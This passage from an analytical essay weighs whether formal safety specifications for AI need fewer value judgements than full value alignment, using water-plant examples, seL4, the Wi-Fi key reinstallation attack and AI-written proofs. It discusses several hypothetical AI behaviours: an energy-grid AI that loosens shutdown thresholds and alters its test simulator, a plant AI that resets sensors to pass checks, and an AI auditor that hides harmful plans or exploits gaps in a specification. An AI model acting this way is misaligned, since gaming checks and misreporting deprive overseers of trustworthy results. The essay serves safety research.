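Suppose there are a trillion outcomes, 1% of them are safe, the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one, and the designer wants a 99% chance of safety. The formula gives a minimum of 6.5 million bits. A ranked list of about 4.6 million safe outcomes would be enough, since the AI could nearly always reach at least one of them, and would take about 37 million bits to write. Labelling all trillion outcomes as safe or unsafe would take about 81 billion bits, over 2,000 times as many as the list,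 and ambitious value alignment would presumably need more than labels. So even in a model where knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about any other, specifying safety takes far less information than fully specifying what the designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues are more worried about the absolute amount of information. For an AI that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one such history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a list of millions or billions of them. The list in the example above would take less than five megabytes. Most of the difference comes from how rare safe outcomes are. Pointing to a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if a random outcome had about a one in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ chance of being safe.

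That might be true if "random outcome" means a random arrangement of everything the AI could observe. But then it makes no sense to treat outcomes as independent, because a short description like "the power grid is still running" rules out nearly all of the arrangements at once. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes are divided into groups of equally good ones. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

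This last step seems wrong for broad groups. Although no controller could produce one exact history of the chlorine level at every tap, a competent one can nearly always produce some history in which every tap stays between 0.2 and 4.0. For that group of histories, $a$ is close to 1, so the factor $1/a$ no longer makes the bound large. The theorems also cover only objectives that score outcomes, whereas a specification can restrict actions, for instance by requiring doses close to those of the existing controller.

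How many value judgements safety requires therefore depends on whether safe outcomes form a few broad groups that people can describe. They do for chlorine but may not for open-ended conversation, and Dalrymple accepts that general-purpose chatbots at human level and above would need ambitious value alignment. So the claim that safety requires as many value judgements as full value alignment is plausible for some uses of AI and false for others.

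### A mother in a burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a well-known source of the claim that any omission is disastrous. It opens with a wish for a healthy body. The wish specifies how fast injuries should heal and how many days of illness are allowed in a year, but it is still incomplete.

Yudkowsky then imagines a machine called an Outcome Pump. A reader who posts as quinesie summarises it as a machine that repeatedly resets the universe until the desired outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and asks for her to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The machine also avoids futures in which the user presses a regret button, but it meets that condition too, because a burning beam crushes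 him before he can reach the button.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky concludes that there are three kinds of genies: those one can safely tell to "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. He later added a note explaining that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want. He denies having argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.

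The Outcome Pump only discards futures in which the wish doesn't come true, without malice or a plan. Suppose that without the machine, a firefighter would carry the mother out with probability 1 in 10,000, and an explosion would throw her out with probability 1 in 1,000. Among the futures the machine keeps, ten in eleven contain the explosion. Adding "alive" to the wish would rule out the explosion. But if she is more likely to break her back jumping from a window than to be carried out by a firefighter, the machine will probably select a future in which she jumps and breaks her back.

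For any harm $H$ and any wish $G$,

$$P(H \mid G) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(G)}.$$

Leaving something out of a wish is dangerous mainly when the wish is unlikely to come true on its own. The wish about the mother had a probability of 0.11%, so the machine can make a harm up to about 900 times more likely. If an engineer wished for every tap to stay in range next week, which had a 98% chance of happening anyway, the machine could make any harm at most about 2% more likely than it already was.

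An AI that perfectly followed Dalrymple's objective for avoiding a locked-in world would be an Outcome Pump, because the objective, like the Pump, discards only the futures in which the goal isn't met. That is reassuring for tasks that usually go well by ordinary means, such as chlorinating water, but much less so for curing a disease that nobody would otherwise cure.

### What happens to things the score leaves out

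*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that formalizes a similar worry. It describes the world by $L$ attributes. People are better off with more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The AI's score counts only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps raising that score as far as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 5 of each, for a utility of 20, and that no attribute can fall below 0. If the AI maximises the sum of the attributes it counts, it drives the others to 0:

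| Attributes that the score counts | Final level of each | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Every omission lowers utility here, but omitting one attribute lowers it much less than omitting three. If the system had started with 3 of each attribute, for a utility of 12, a score that counted only two attributes would even have left people better off.

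The theorem has a worse conclusion because it allows the omitted attributes to fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising any incomplete score can leave people with arbitrarily low utility if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

How far the unscored attribute can fall matters a lot. Suppose two attributes satisfy $x+y\le 0$ and utility is $2-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$, so each further loss hurts more and each further gain helps less. The world starts at $x=y=0$, where utility is 0, and the AI's score counts only $x$, so the AI lowers $y$ to raise $x$. If $y$ can't fall below −1, utility ends at about −1.1. If $y$ can fall to −5, utility ends at about −146.

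NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, but one reviewer wrote that its theorem amounts roughly to the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the possible states is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review also raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Both points are fair, but the theorem is still a reason to ask what a specification leaves out and how much worse those things could get.

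A safety specification can limit how far diversity and well-being fall. Suppose the recommender still maximises only revenue and engagement, but engineers require diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or more. Utility then ends at 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. The engineers had to list what matters and set a rough minimum for each item, but they didn't need to know how much revenue a given amount of diversity is worth. If they forget the minimum for well-being, utility ends at 17.0. That loss is tolerable only because well-being can't fall below 0 in this example.

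### Keeping within a limit while maximising a score

Proponents reply that a system only has to satisfy a constraint, while the theorem assumes that it keeps raising a score forever. If the recommender only has to reach 6 for revenue and 6 for engagement, it can stop there. That leaves enough room for 3.7 each of diversity and well-being, giving a utility of 19.5. The AI no longer has a reason to drive diversity and well-being to 0, but it has no reason to protect them either. If it let them fall to 0, utility would be 12.

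The usual reply is that people who give an AI a constraint usually also want it to do a task as well as possible. If the specification forbids the best plan because it is harmful, the AI turns to the best remaining plan, which may be another harmful one that the specification's writers didn't think of. Researchers call this the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

Suppose engineers tell the water plant's AI to save as much money as it can while every chlorine sensor reads between 0.2 and 4.0. It has these plans to choose from:

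| Plan | Saving per day | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Add no chlorine at night | $900 | Yes |
| Add chlorine only to pipes that have sensors | $800 | Yes |
| Reset the sensors so that they read too high | $790 | Yes |
| Buy a cheaper, contaminated chemical | $600 | Yes |
| Match the pumps more closely to demand | $300 | No |

The rule about sensor readings blocks only the first plan, so the AI picks the second. If the engineers forbid that plan too, the AI resets the sensors. The engineers have to block four plans before the AI chooses the harmless one.

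Marklund and colleagues give a similar example. An AI maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. They write that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

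Whether this is fatal depends on how common harmful plans are among the ones that score best. Let $h$ be the share of those plans that are harmful. Suppose the specification forbids a share $f$ of the harmful ones, picked at random, and none of the harmless ones. The chance that the best remaining plan is harmful is then

$$\frac{h(1-f)}{h(1-f)+(1-h)}.$$

Suppose a specification catches 99% of harmful plans. If a tenth of the best plans are harmful, the chance that a plan that passes is harmful is about 0.1%. If 99% of the best plans are harmful, the chance is about 50%. Both figures are too low if the harmful plans the specification misses are also the ones that score highest.

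Asking for a smaller saving can make a harmful choice less likely. Suppose the engineers want to save only $100 a day, 20 other harmless plans achieve this, and the AI picks at random from the permitted plans that meet the target. Even if the engineers have blocked only the first plan in the table, the chance of a harmful choice is 3 in 24, whereas an AI that maximised savings would certainly choose a harmful plan.

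Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the AI does better than a plan chosen without that information. The proof assumes only that, among plans that look equally good in advance, some turn out better than others. It shows that a safe level of pressure exists but doesn't identify that level.

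People also have a better chance of surviving an omission if they can correct it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they update the score often enough relative to how fast the AI changes the world. The proof assumes that the AI wastes no resources and that people know which attributes matter most to them at each moment. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare specifying an AI's objective to writing a contract, which can't cover every situation either. Contracts mostly work anyway because the parties can renegotiate and courts can fill the gaps. People would have no time to make such corrections if an AI did something irreversible within an hour.

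So the claim that any omission is disastrous depends on several assumptions all being true. Whatever the specification omits must be able to get much worse, the AI must keep optimizing after it has done well enough, many of the highest-scoring plans must be harmful, and people must be too slow to intervene. All of this could be true of a powerful AI told to make as much money as possible in the world economy. It is much less likely for a controller that can only change the speed of a chlorine pump, because it can't reset the sensors or buy a different chemical.

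### Recent arguments that specifications only move the problem

Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of human values faces three old philosophical problems. The first is Hume's gap between facts and values. The second, which he takes from Isaiah Berlin, is that some values have no common scale. The third is an extended version of the "frame problem", by which he means that a fixed description of values won't fit situations that the AI's own operation creates.

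In one of his examples, developers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it takes consequential actions. The assistant then becomes so much a part of users' lives that they agree to things they would never have approved without that relationship. It still gets explicit approval every time, but that approval no longer shows what the developers wanted it to show.

His main argument is that the known solutions undermine one another. For example, a designer might respect conflicting values by giving an AI several objectives without fixed weights. But the AI still has to weigh the objectives to choose an action, and by then the use of the AI may have changed what they mean.

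This is a reasonable case that nobody has yet found a fixed specification of values that avoids all three problems. Spizzirri says it doesn't prove that none could exist. He also predicts that the gap between good behaviour in training and good behaviour elsewhere will grow as systems become more capable. As evidence, he cites experiments in which models misbehaved more when they had tools and autonomy than in ordinary evaluations. Those results fit his prediction, but they don't establish that fixed specifications caused the misbehaviour.

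His argument also gives critics of safety specifications only limited support. It applies to learned reward models as much as to written principles, so it doesn't make value alignment look easier. He says the problem is "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and he accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor. Berlin's point is also a bigger problem for ranking values than for setting a boundary. One resident may care most about infection and another about cancer, and both can accept a range of 0.2 to 4.0 without agreeing on which risk is worse.

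Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writes that reward models, preference data and written principles "shift the alignment problem to the specification itself". He supports this with research on systems that exploit flaws in their scores. The research is good evidence that such flaws exist, but it doesn't establish that the problem is as large after the shift as before. The new problem can be easier than the old one. For example, a lock lets people guard a key instead of a house, which most find easier.

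The formal results that Großmann cites mostly concern the difficulty of checking whether a system meets a specification. For instance, verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This makes verification hard but implies nothing about how many value judgements a specification needs. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He criticises Guaranteed Safe AI because its guarantees are conditional on the specification and the world model, which is also how Dalrymple and colleagues define them.

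One of Großmann's own examples suggests that some failures of specification have little to do with values. An AI helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same work could help someone cause harm. Nobody's values have changed, but the people who wrote the specification were missing a fact about biology that a complete account of human values wouldn't have included.

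Großmann also considers a proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Proponents of safety specifications now have to define one too.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Ammann expects that as AI systems find more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In her thesis, she treats setting an acceptable level of risk as partly a problem of eliciting and aggregating people's preferences. She wants processes in which diverse groups deliberate about risks, and bargaining methods that can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. The people affected should see the result as legitimate.

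A small example illustrates why the choice of method matters. Suppose a town has to choose a maximum chlorine level. Half of the residents mainly fear infection and the other half mainly fear by-products, and each group rates the options from 0 to 10:

| Maximum level (milligrams per litre) | Group that fears infection | Group that fears by-products | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
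| 2.0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 30 |
| 4.0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

Maximising the sum of the ratings selects 4.0. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method in economics, instead maximises the product of the groups' gains over having no agreement. If both groups rate having no agreement at 0, this method selects 2.0.

But suppose that without an agreement the plant would keep its current dose, which the group that fears infection rates at 4 and the other group rates at 0. The product is then $1\times 6=6$ for a limit of 2.0 and $6\times 2=12$ for 4.0, so bargaining selects 4.0 too. The answer also changes if somebody has misjudged a preference. If having no agreement is again worth 0 to everyone, but the group that fears by-products actually rates 4.0 at 4, the product for 4.0 rises to 40. A verifier could check a controller against either limit but couldn't determine which one the town should have.

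Choosing among the three limits is a contested value judgement. It is also a small one, because specifying the choice takes less than two bits. The critics are right that engineers can't avoid the decision, but the town can make it without agreeing on anything else.

Ammann's criterion for success is more demanding. She wants specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That sounds a lot like aligning an AI with what people would want if they thought it through, a task Dalrymple hoped to postpone. The two aims still differ in scope, since residents can reflect on a limit for chlorine without reflecting on everything they value, but the difference shrinks as a system affects more of people's lives.

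Deciding who should take part is also much harder when the risk is global. Dalrymple's threshold of one catastrophe per millennium implies a chance of about 10% per century. Some people might accept that in exchange for cures and economic growth, while others would consider it outrageous. People not yet born would also bear part of the risk. Ammann reports that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through such verified checks has become less likely since the programme began. Without such an agreement, each company or government may choose its own threshold for a risk that everyone shares.

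## What people can and cannot check by reading a specification

Once a town has set a chlorine limit, its residents need a way to find out whether the plant's AI has to respect it. Proponents say that specifications, besides being short, have the advantage of being explicit, so outsiders can read one, dispute a clause, compare it with last year's version and reuse it for another AI. Outsiders can't predict how an AI will behave from a learned reward model or a list of the principles trained into it.

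There is a much stronger argument that people can read a specification than that they can know what it implies. Engineers have written and audited software specifications for decades, so there is decent evidence about what readers catch and what they miss.

### What outsiders can do with a written text

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three benefits of making specifications explicit. The public can help set the criteria for risk, whereas developers often keep a chatbot's standing instructions opaque or secret. Parties who don't trust each other can each audit the guarantee themselves. Developers can also reuse a specification, which makes them less tempted to skip safety work.

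A company can publish the principles it trains into a chatbot, number the versions and invite objections, but only a formal specification comes with a verifier. A resident who wants a maximum of 3.0 milligrams per litre can use the verifier to check for herself whether the current controller would meet that limit.

A verifier also helps people combine their changes. Ammann's programme at ARIA aims to store specifications as structured objects, so that software can identify the constraint that clashing edits violate. Suppose a town has one pump, and a fifth of the chlorine survives the journey to the farthest tap. With chlorine limits of 0.2 and 4.0, any dose from 1.0 to 4.0 works. One engineer raises the minimum to 0.5, which requires a dose of at least 2.5. Another lowers the maximum to 2.0. Either change alone leaves some workable doses, but both together leave none. Ordinary version-control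 software would merge the two edits without reporting a conflict if they were far enough apart in the file.

People who didn't carry out the verification also need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them, which Ammann treats as an open problem. The town could read a sensible specification and a valid proof for version 7 of the controller while the plant runs version 8. Ammann thinks that techniques from supply-chain security might help, and that a supplier with trade secrets could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Residents would still have to see the statement itself before they could object to it.

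### What a short rule can leave out

Consider a rule that almost anyone would approve on a first reading: whenever a sensor detects contamination, the plant closes the valve within ten minutes. If $s(t)$ means that the sensor reports contamination at minute $t$ and $v(t)$ means that the valve is closed, the formal version is

$$\text{for every } t \text{ with } s(t), \text{ there is some } t' \in [t,\, t+10] \text{ with } v(t').$$

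A plant that closes the valve for one second and then reopens it satisfies this rule. So does a plant with a broken sensor, because $s(t)$ is never true and so the rule requires nothing. Logicians call the second case vacuous satisfaction. A reader can find both gaps in this single line, but only by looking for behaviour that fits the words and defeats their purpose, which is a different skill from understanding the words.

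Readers can misjudge a numerical limit in the same way. One of Ammann's examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Suppose the baseline is again a plant with its pumps off, and the town would then have a 5% chance of a disease outbreak each month. A limit of one in 10,000 per month above that baseline would allow a 5.01% chance, even though the limit sounds strict.

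In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested how well people can check formal specifications by reading them. They asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether specifications would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones because they tended to approve what they read, and those who knew formal methods were often overconfident.

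This is one small experiment with a made-up game, and an expert auditing a real plant would have more time and better tools. But a tendency to approve is the wrong bias for a safety audit. It also weakens the claim that explicit rules are easy to check because people can read them, at least when people have no other way to check them.

Longer specifications are harder to check because clauses interact. A chemist can check 300 contaminant limits one at a time, but those limits form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, any of which could produce an effect that no single limit has. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but nobody can confirm that by reading the specification.

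### What there is to read in seL4

The best-known case of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel, which controls the memory and processor time that other programs get. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that the kernel's C code behaves as an abstract specification describes.

| Part of seL4 | Approximate lines | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
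| Abstract specification | 4,900 | People |
| C code | 8,700 | The proof covers it |
| Proof | 200,000 | A proof-checking program |

The proof is 23 times as long as the kernel's code and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Nobody has to read the proof, which leaves people with far less to read. Reading the specification instead of the code reduces the reading much less, because the specification is more than half as long as the code. Each line is easier to follow because the specification leaves out details such as how the kernel lays out its data, but anyone who wants to know everything the kernel is supposed to do still has to read thousands of lines.

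The seL4 researchers reduced how much of the specification people have to read by proving further theorems about it. In 2011 they proved that no program can change data it lacks permission to change, and in 2013 they proved that information can't leak between programs the system keeps apart. A customer can judge whether she wants those two properties without following how every operation works. For an AI, the equivalent would be a long technical specification together with a proof that it implies a few statements residents can understand.

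Short statements also have hidden conditions. The 2013 theorem doesn't cover timing, so one program might still learn another's secrets by measuring how long its own operations take. The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. The researchers stated these limits openly, but a customer who read only "information can't leak" would miss them and wouldn't know what else to check.

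Working on the proof also exposed mistakes that the specification's writers had missed. During the first stage, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed version. About half concerned bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. These experts knew the kernel intimately, so careful reading by a capable team was evidently not enough to find them all.

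### Bugs in systems that people had proved correct

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for the bugs that remain after a proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate several computers so that they behave like one reliable service. The researchers reviewed the code and tested it, and found 16 bugs:

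| Where the fault lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols that the original teams had verified, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked. These counts aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many bugs the search missed.

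One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the service to carry out each client's request exactly once. A bank that relied on the specification alone could have had a provably correct system that paid the same salary twice. The missing requirement is short and nobody would dispute it, so this kind of error comes from failing to think of a requirement and has little to do with the complexity of human values.

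Even a perfect reader of the specifications would have caught at most three of the 16 bugs. Eleven came from wrong assumptions, for example about how the operating system delivers data. In Guaranteed Safe AI's terms, most of these are errors in the world model. A resident who reads "chlorine between 0.2 and 4.0 at every tap" won't learn that the software between the sensor and the controller drops every tenth reading. So an audit must also cover the assumptions, which are often longer and more technical than the specification.

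Wi-Fi is a clearer example of a missing property. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, they exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol without learning the key or contradicting the proof.

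The attack works like this:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. An attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the network sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and starts the numbering over.
4. Two packets now have the same key and the same number, so the phone encrypts both with the same string of bits, $k$.

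If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two packets and $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying, the attacker sees $c_1 = p_1 \oplus k$ and $c_2 = p_2 \oplus k$. Adding them cancels the unknown string:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

An attacker who can guess the first packet, such as a standard greeting to a website, can then compute the second.

The proof did not cover when a device installs the key. The statement it proved was public, true and easy to approve, since "the key stays secret" sounds like what a user wants. But users wanted their messages to stay secret, and the key's secrecy was a proxy for that. The mistake was worse because practically every Wi-Fi device followed the same standard. Similarly, if 50 towns copied one faulty chlorine specification, all 50 would have the same gap.

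The case also supports the proponents in one respect, because it shows that explicit specifications are easy to correct after somebody finds a gap. Finding this one took 12 years, but once Vanhoef and Piessens had found the attack, researchers could state exactly what was missing. Cas Cremers and colleagues (2020) built a more detailed model of the protocol, including the installation of keys, and proved that the repaired version resists such attacks.

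### Proofs on a scale that nobody could read

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proofs run to 180 million lines. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that pace the proofs would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison is crude because each line written by an AI may well contain less, but proofs clearly take far less human labor than they did.

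Fuzz tests run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that Claude converted each existing fuzz test into a formal specification and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the results.

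The work revealed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Testers would have been very unlikely to find it, since there are about $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that size. When people can state a property in a line, an AI that writes proofs, combined with a small program that checks them, seems very powerful.

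But "doesn't crash" is an unusually convenient property because it means nearly the same thing for every library. It leaves out most of what users want, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would pass. The property also depends on the test it came from. If a fuzz test always opens a file before reading it, a proof based on that test may not cover a program that reads first. Anthropic stresses that the guarantees extend only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof (РБК-Украина). These proofs covered programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated version of Linux.

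Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard RFC 1950 (OpenNET). This proof is closer to what users want because it covers correct output as well as the absence of crashes. Engineers had agreed on a precise text in 1996, which made the proof possible and lets a reader compare the formal version with that text clause by clause. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for an AI that gives advice or runs a company.

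Quick proofs also make it easier to change a specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that when people do the verification, they have to redo much of it whenever the requirements change. Its author, a specialist in formal methods who worked with a fleet of AI agents, found that verification at AI speed made him more productive instead of slowing him down, though he cautions that this is one person's experience. Still, if a new proof takes an afternoon, a town can correct its specification much more often.

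As AI takes over writing proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions". This change also removes a safeguard. When a proof took 20 person-years, the experts writing it spent that time looking for ways the specification might be wrong, and the seL4 team found many. If an AI writes the proof overnight, nobody learns about the specification's flaws this way. An AI that notices a gap in the specification might report it, or might use it to finish the proof.

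### Specifications that an AI writes

People could also ask an AI to write the specification. Three common errors are making it too weak, too strong or vacuous. For a program that should sort a list of numbers, "The output is in ascending order" is too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input as well is still too weak, because the program could return a row of zeros. "Each number in the output is larger than the one before" is too strong, because it rules out the correct output for a list that contains the same number twice. A specification that applies only to lists with fewer than zero entries is vacuous, because no such lists exist and every program therefore satisfies it.

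Two benchmarks from 2025 measured how often models avoided such errors. VERINA, by Zhe Ye and colleagues, has 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. With one try per task, only about half of the best model's specifications both excluded wrong answers and allowed right ones. That model's proofs succeeded less than 5% of the time. In CLEVER, a harder test by Amitayush Thakur and colleagues, the model had to write a specification provably equivalent to a hidden one written by people, and then a program that provably met it. The best approach completed one of 161 problems.

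Those models are old, and the proof rates in particular are far out of date. A newer experiment gives a better idea of whether current models can work out what a program is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug violates a rule the program should follow, often one its developers never wrote down. In some trials the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it.

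| Method | Bugs found when the model inferred the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof that the program is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The model found practically all of the bugs when it was given the right rule, but missed about half or more without it. Part of this difference is probably because a rule that the program is known to break also hints at where to look. But the result fits Ammann's view that the hard part is shifting from the proof to the specification.

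Models are also getting better at the hard part. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the twelve bugs that at least one model recognised, and five of the nine that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 found none of those nine, so Mythos 5.2 is still a big improvement on them.

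Applying these rates to safety specifications for powerful AI would be a mistake. Code contains a lot of evidence about what its programmers intended, such as function names and the checks they included, but there is less evidence of this kind about what a town means by "harm". Researchers in the experiment could also confirm a discovery by comparing the faulty program with its repaired version, whereas people checking a safety specification have no repaired version of the world to compare with.

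### Tools that look for gaps

Ammann's programme aims for tools that help people build justified confidence in a specification by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tools should also help people articulate requirements that are hard to put into words or spread across several parties. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and there is little direct evidence yet that such tools work for AI safety specifications, though there is some useful evidence from software.

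Some tools produce examples of what a specification permits. For the federal rule on average chlorine, a solver set to find the highest monthly level that still complies would quickly produce a year with one appalling month. A resident could object to that without understanding the formula. Chris Newcombe and colleagues (2015) reported a similar experience at Amazon Web Services, where engineers wrote models of their systems' designs. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in such a model, found a way for the database DynamoDB to lose data. The shortest sequence that caused the loss had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had not caught the fault.

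The engineers in that case already had the right property, which was that the database shouldn't lose data, and the checker found a design that violated it. When the property itself is wrong, a machine can produce examples that satisfy it, but a person has to recognise which of them are bad. People can do this well when the example is a month of dangerous chlorine levels, but less well for the emails and calendar changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where there was no clear majority judgment on about a quarter of the cases.

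Another approach is to have two teams write specifications independently and use a machine to find a case where the two specifications differ. Suppose one draft allows chlorine to be below 0.2 for at most 30 minutes a day in total, and the other allows it for at most 30 minutes at a stretch. A machine could prove that the second permits everything the first does, and could give an example of a day that only the second permits, such as one with ten 20-minute dips. The engineers can then decide whether such a day should be allowed.

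This would not show them the gaps that both drafts share. Neither draft limits how far the chlorine may fall, so both allow a tap to have none for 25 minutes. If each team has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a given hazard, both will overlook it 1% of the time. But if half of each team's oversights come from an assumption that everyone in the field makes, both will overlook it about 5% of the time. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Two specifications written by copies of the same AI would probably share even more oversights.

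A tool can also deliberately damage the program and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification doesn't cover the damaged part. With IronFleet, deleting the code that discards repeated requests should have revealed that nothing in the specification required it. The method takes little work now that an AI can attempt thousands of proofs, and no one has to guess in advance what is missing. But it can only reveal omissions about things the program already does. If a controller has no code for informing the fire brigade before a shut-off, deleting code can't reveal that the specification fails to require it.

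These searches all run inside the world model, so they can't find examples involving anything it leaves out. They can also produce more findings than people can read. Anthropic's bug experiment turned up 316 bugs that weren't in the original set, and the researchers used a language model to verify them and remove duplicates. That was sensible, but the audit then relied partly on an AI's judgement, which specifications were supposed to make unnecessary. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people start using an application.

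What the tools find depends on how thoroughly they search as well as what they search for. If one in 1,000 permitted plans is harmful, an auditor who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But the AI doesn't pick plans at random, and the harmful ones may score best. An audit of typical behaviour can therefore approve a specification that fails on the first day of use.

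The auditor's tools need to search about as hard as the AI will, and with the same goal. One way to do this is to have the AI itself look for harmful plans that the specification permits. Any plan it reports is useful, because people can examine the plan without trusting the AI. Finding none is reassuring only if the AI really tried, and an AI with bad goals would have reason to hide the plans most useful to it. For two pumps and 288 pairs of doses, an ordinary program can check every permitted plan, so nobody has to rely on the AI's honesty.

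## How hard it is to align learned values

Writing a safety specification could still be easier than aligning an AI's values, even if the specification has gaps. To be aligned, an AI has to learn from demonstrations, ratings or text what people want, and then act on it.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's reward function, a score for how much she values each action or outcome, from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without assumptions about how she makes decisions. Let $\pi$ be her behaviour, and let $R_\pi$ be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Let $p$ be a way of deciding that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and $-p$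 one that always picks the lowest. Then

$$p(R_\pi) = \pi,$$

$$(-p)(-R_\pi) = \pi.$$

Suppose the operator of a water plant adds chlorine whenever its level at a tap gets low. She may want clean water and choose well, or she may want contaminated water and always make the worst choice for getting it. She may also want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations predict everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer can't show which is right.

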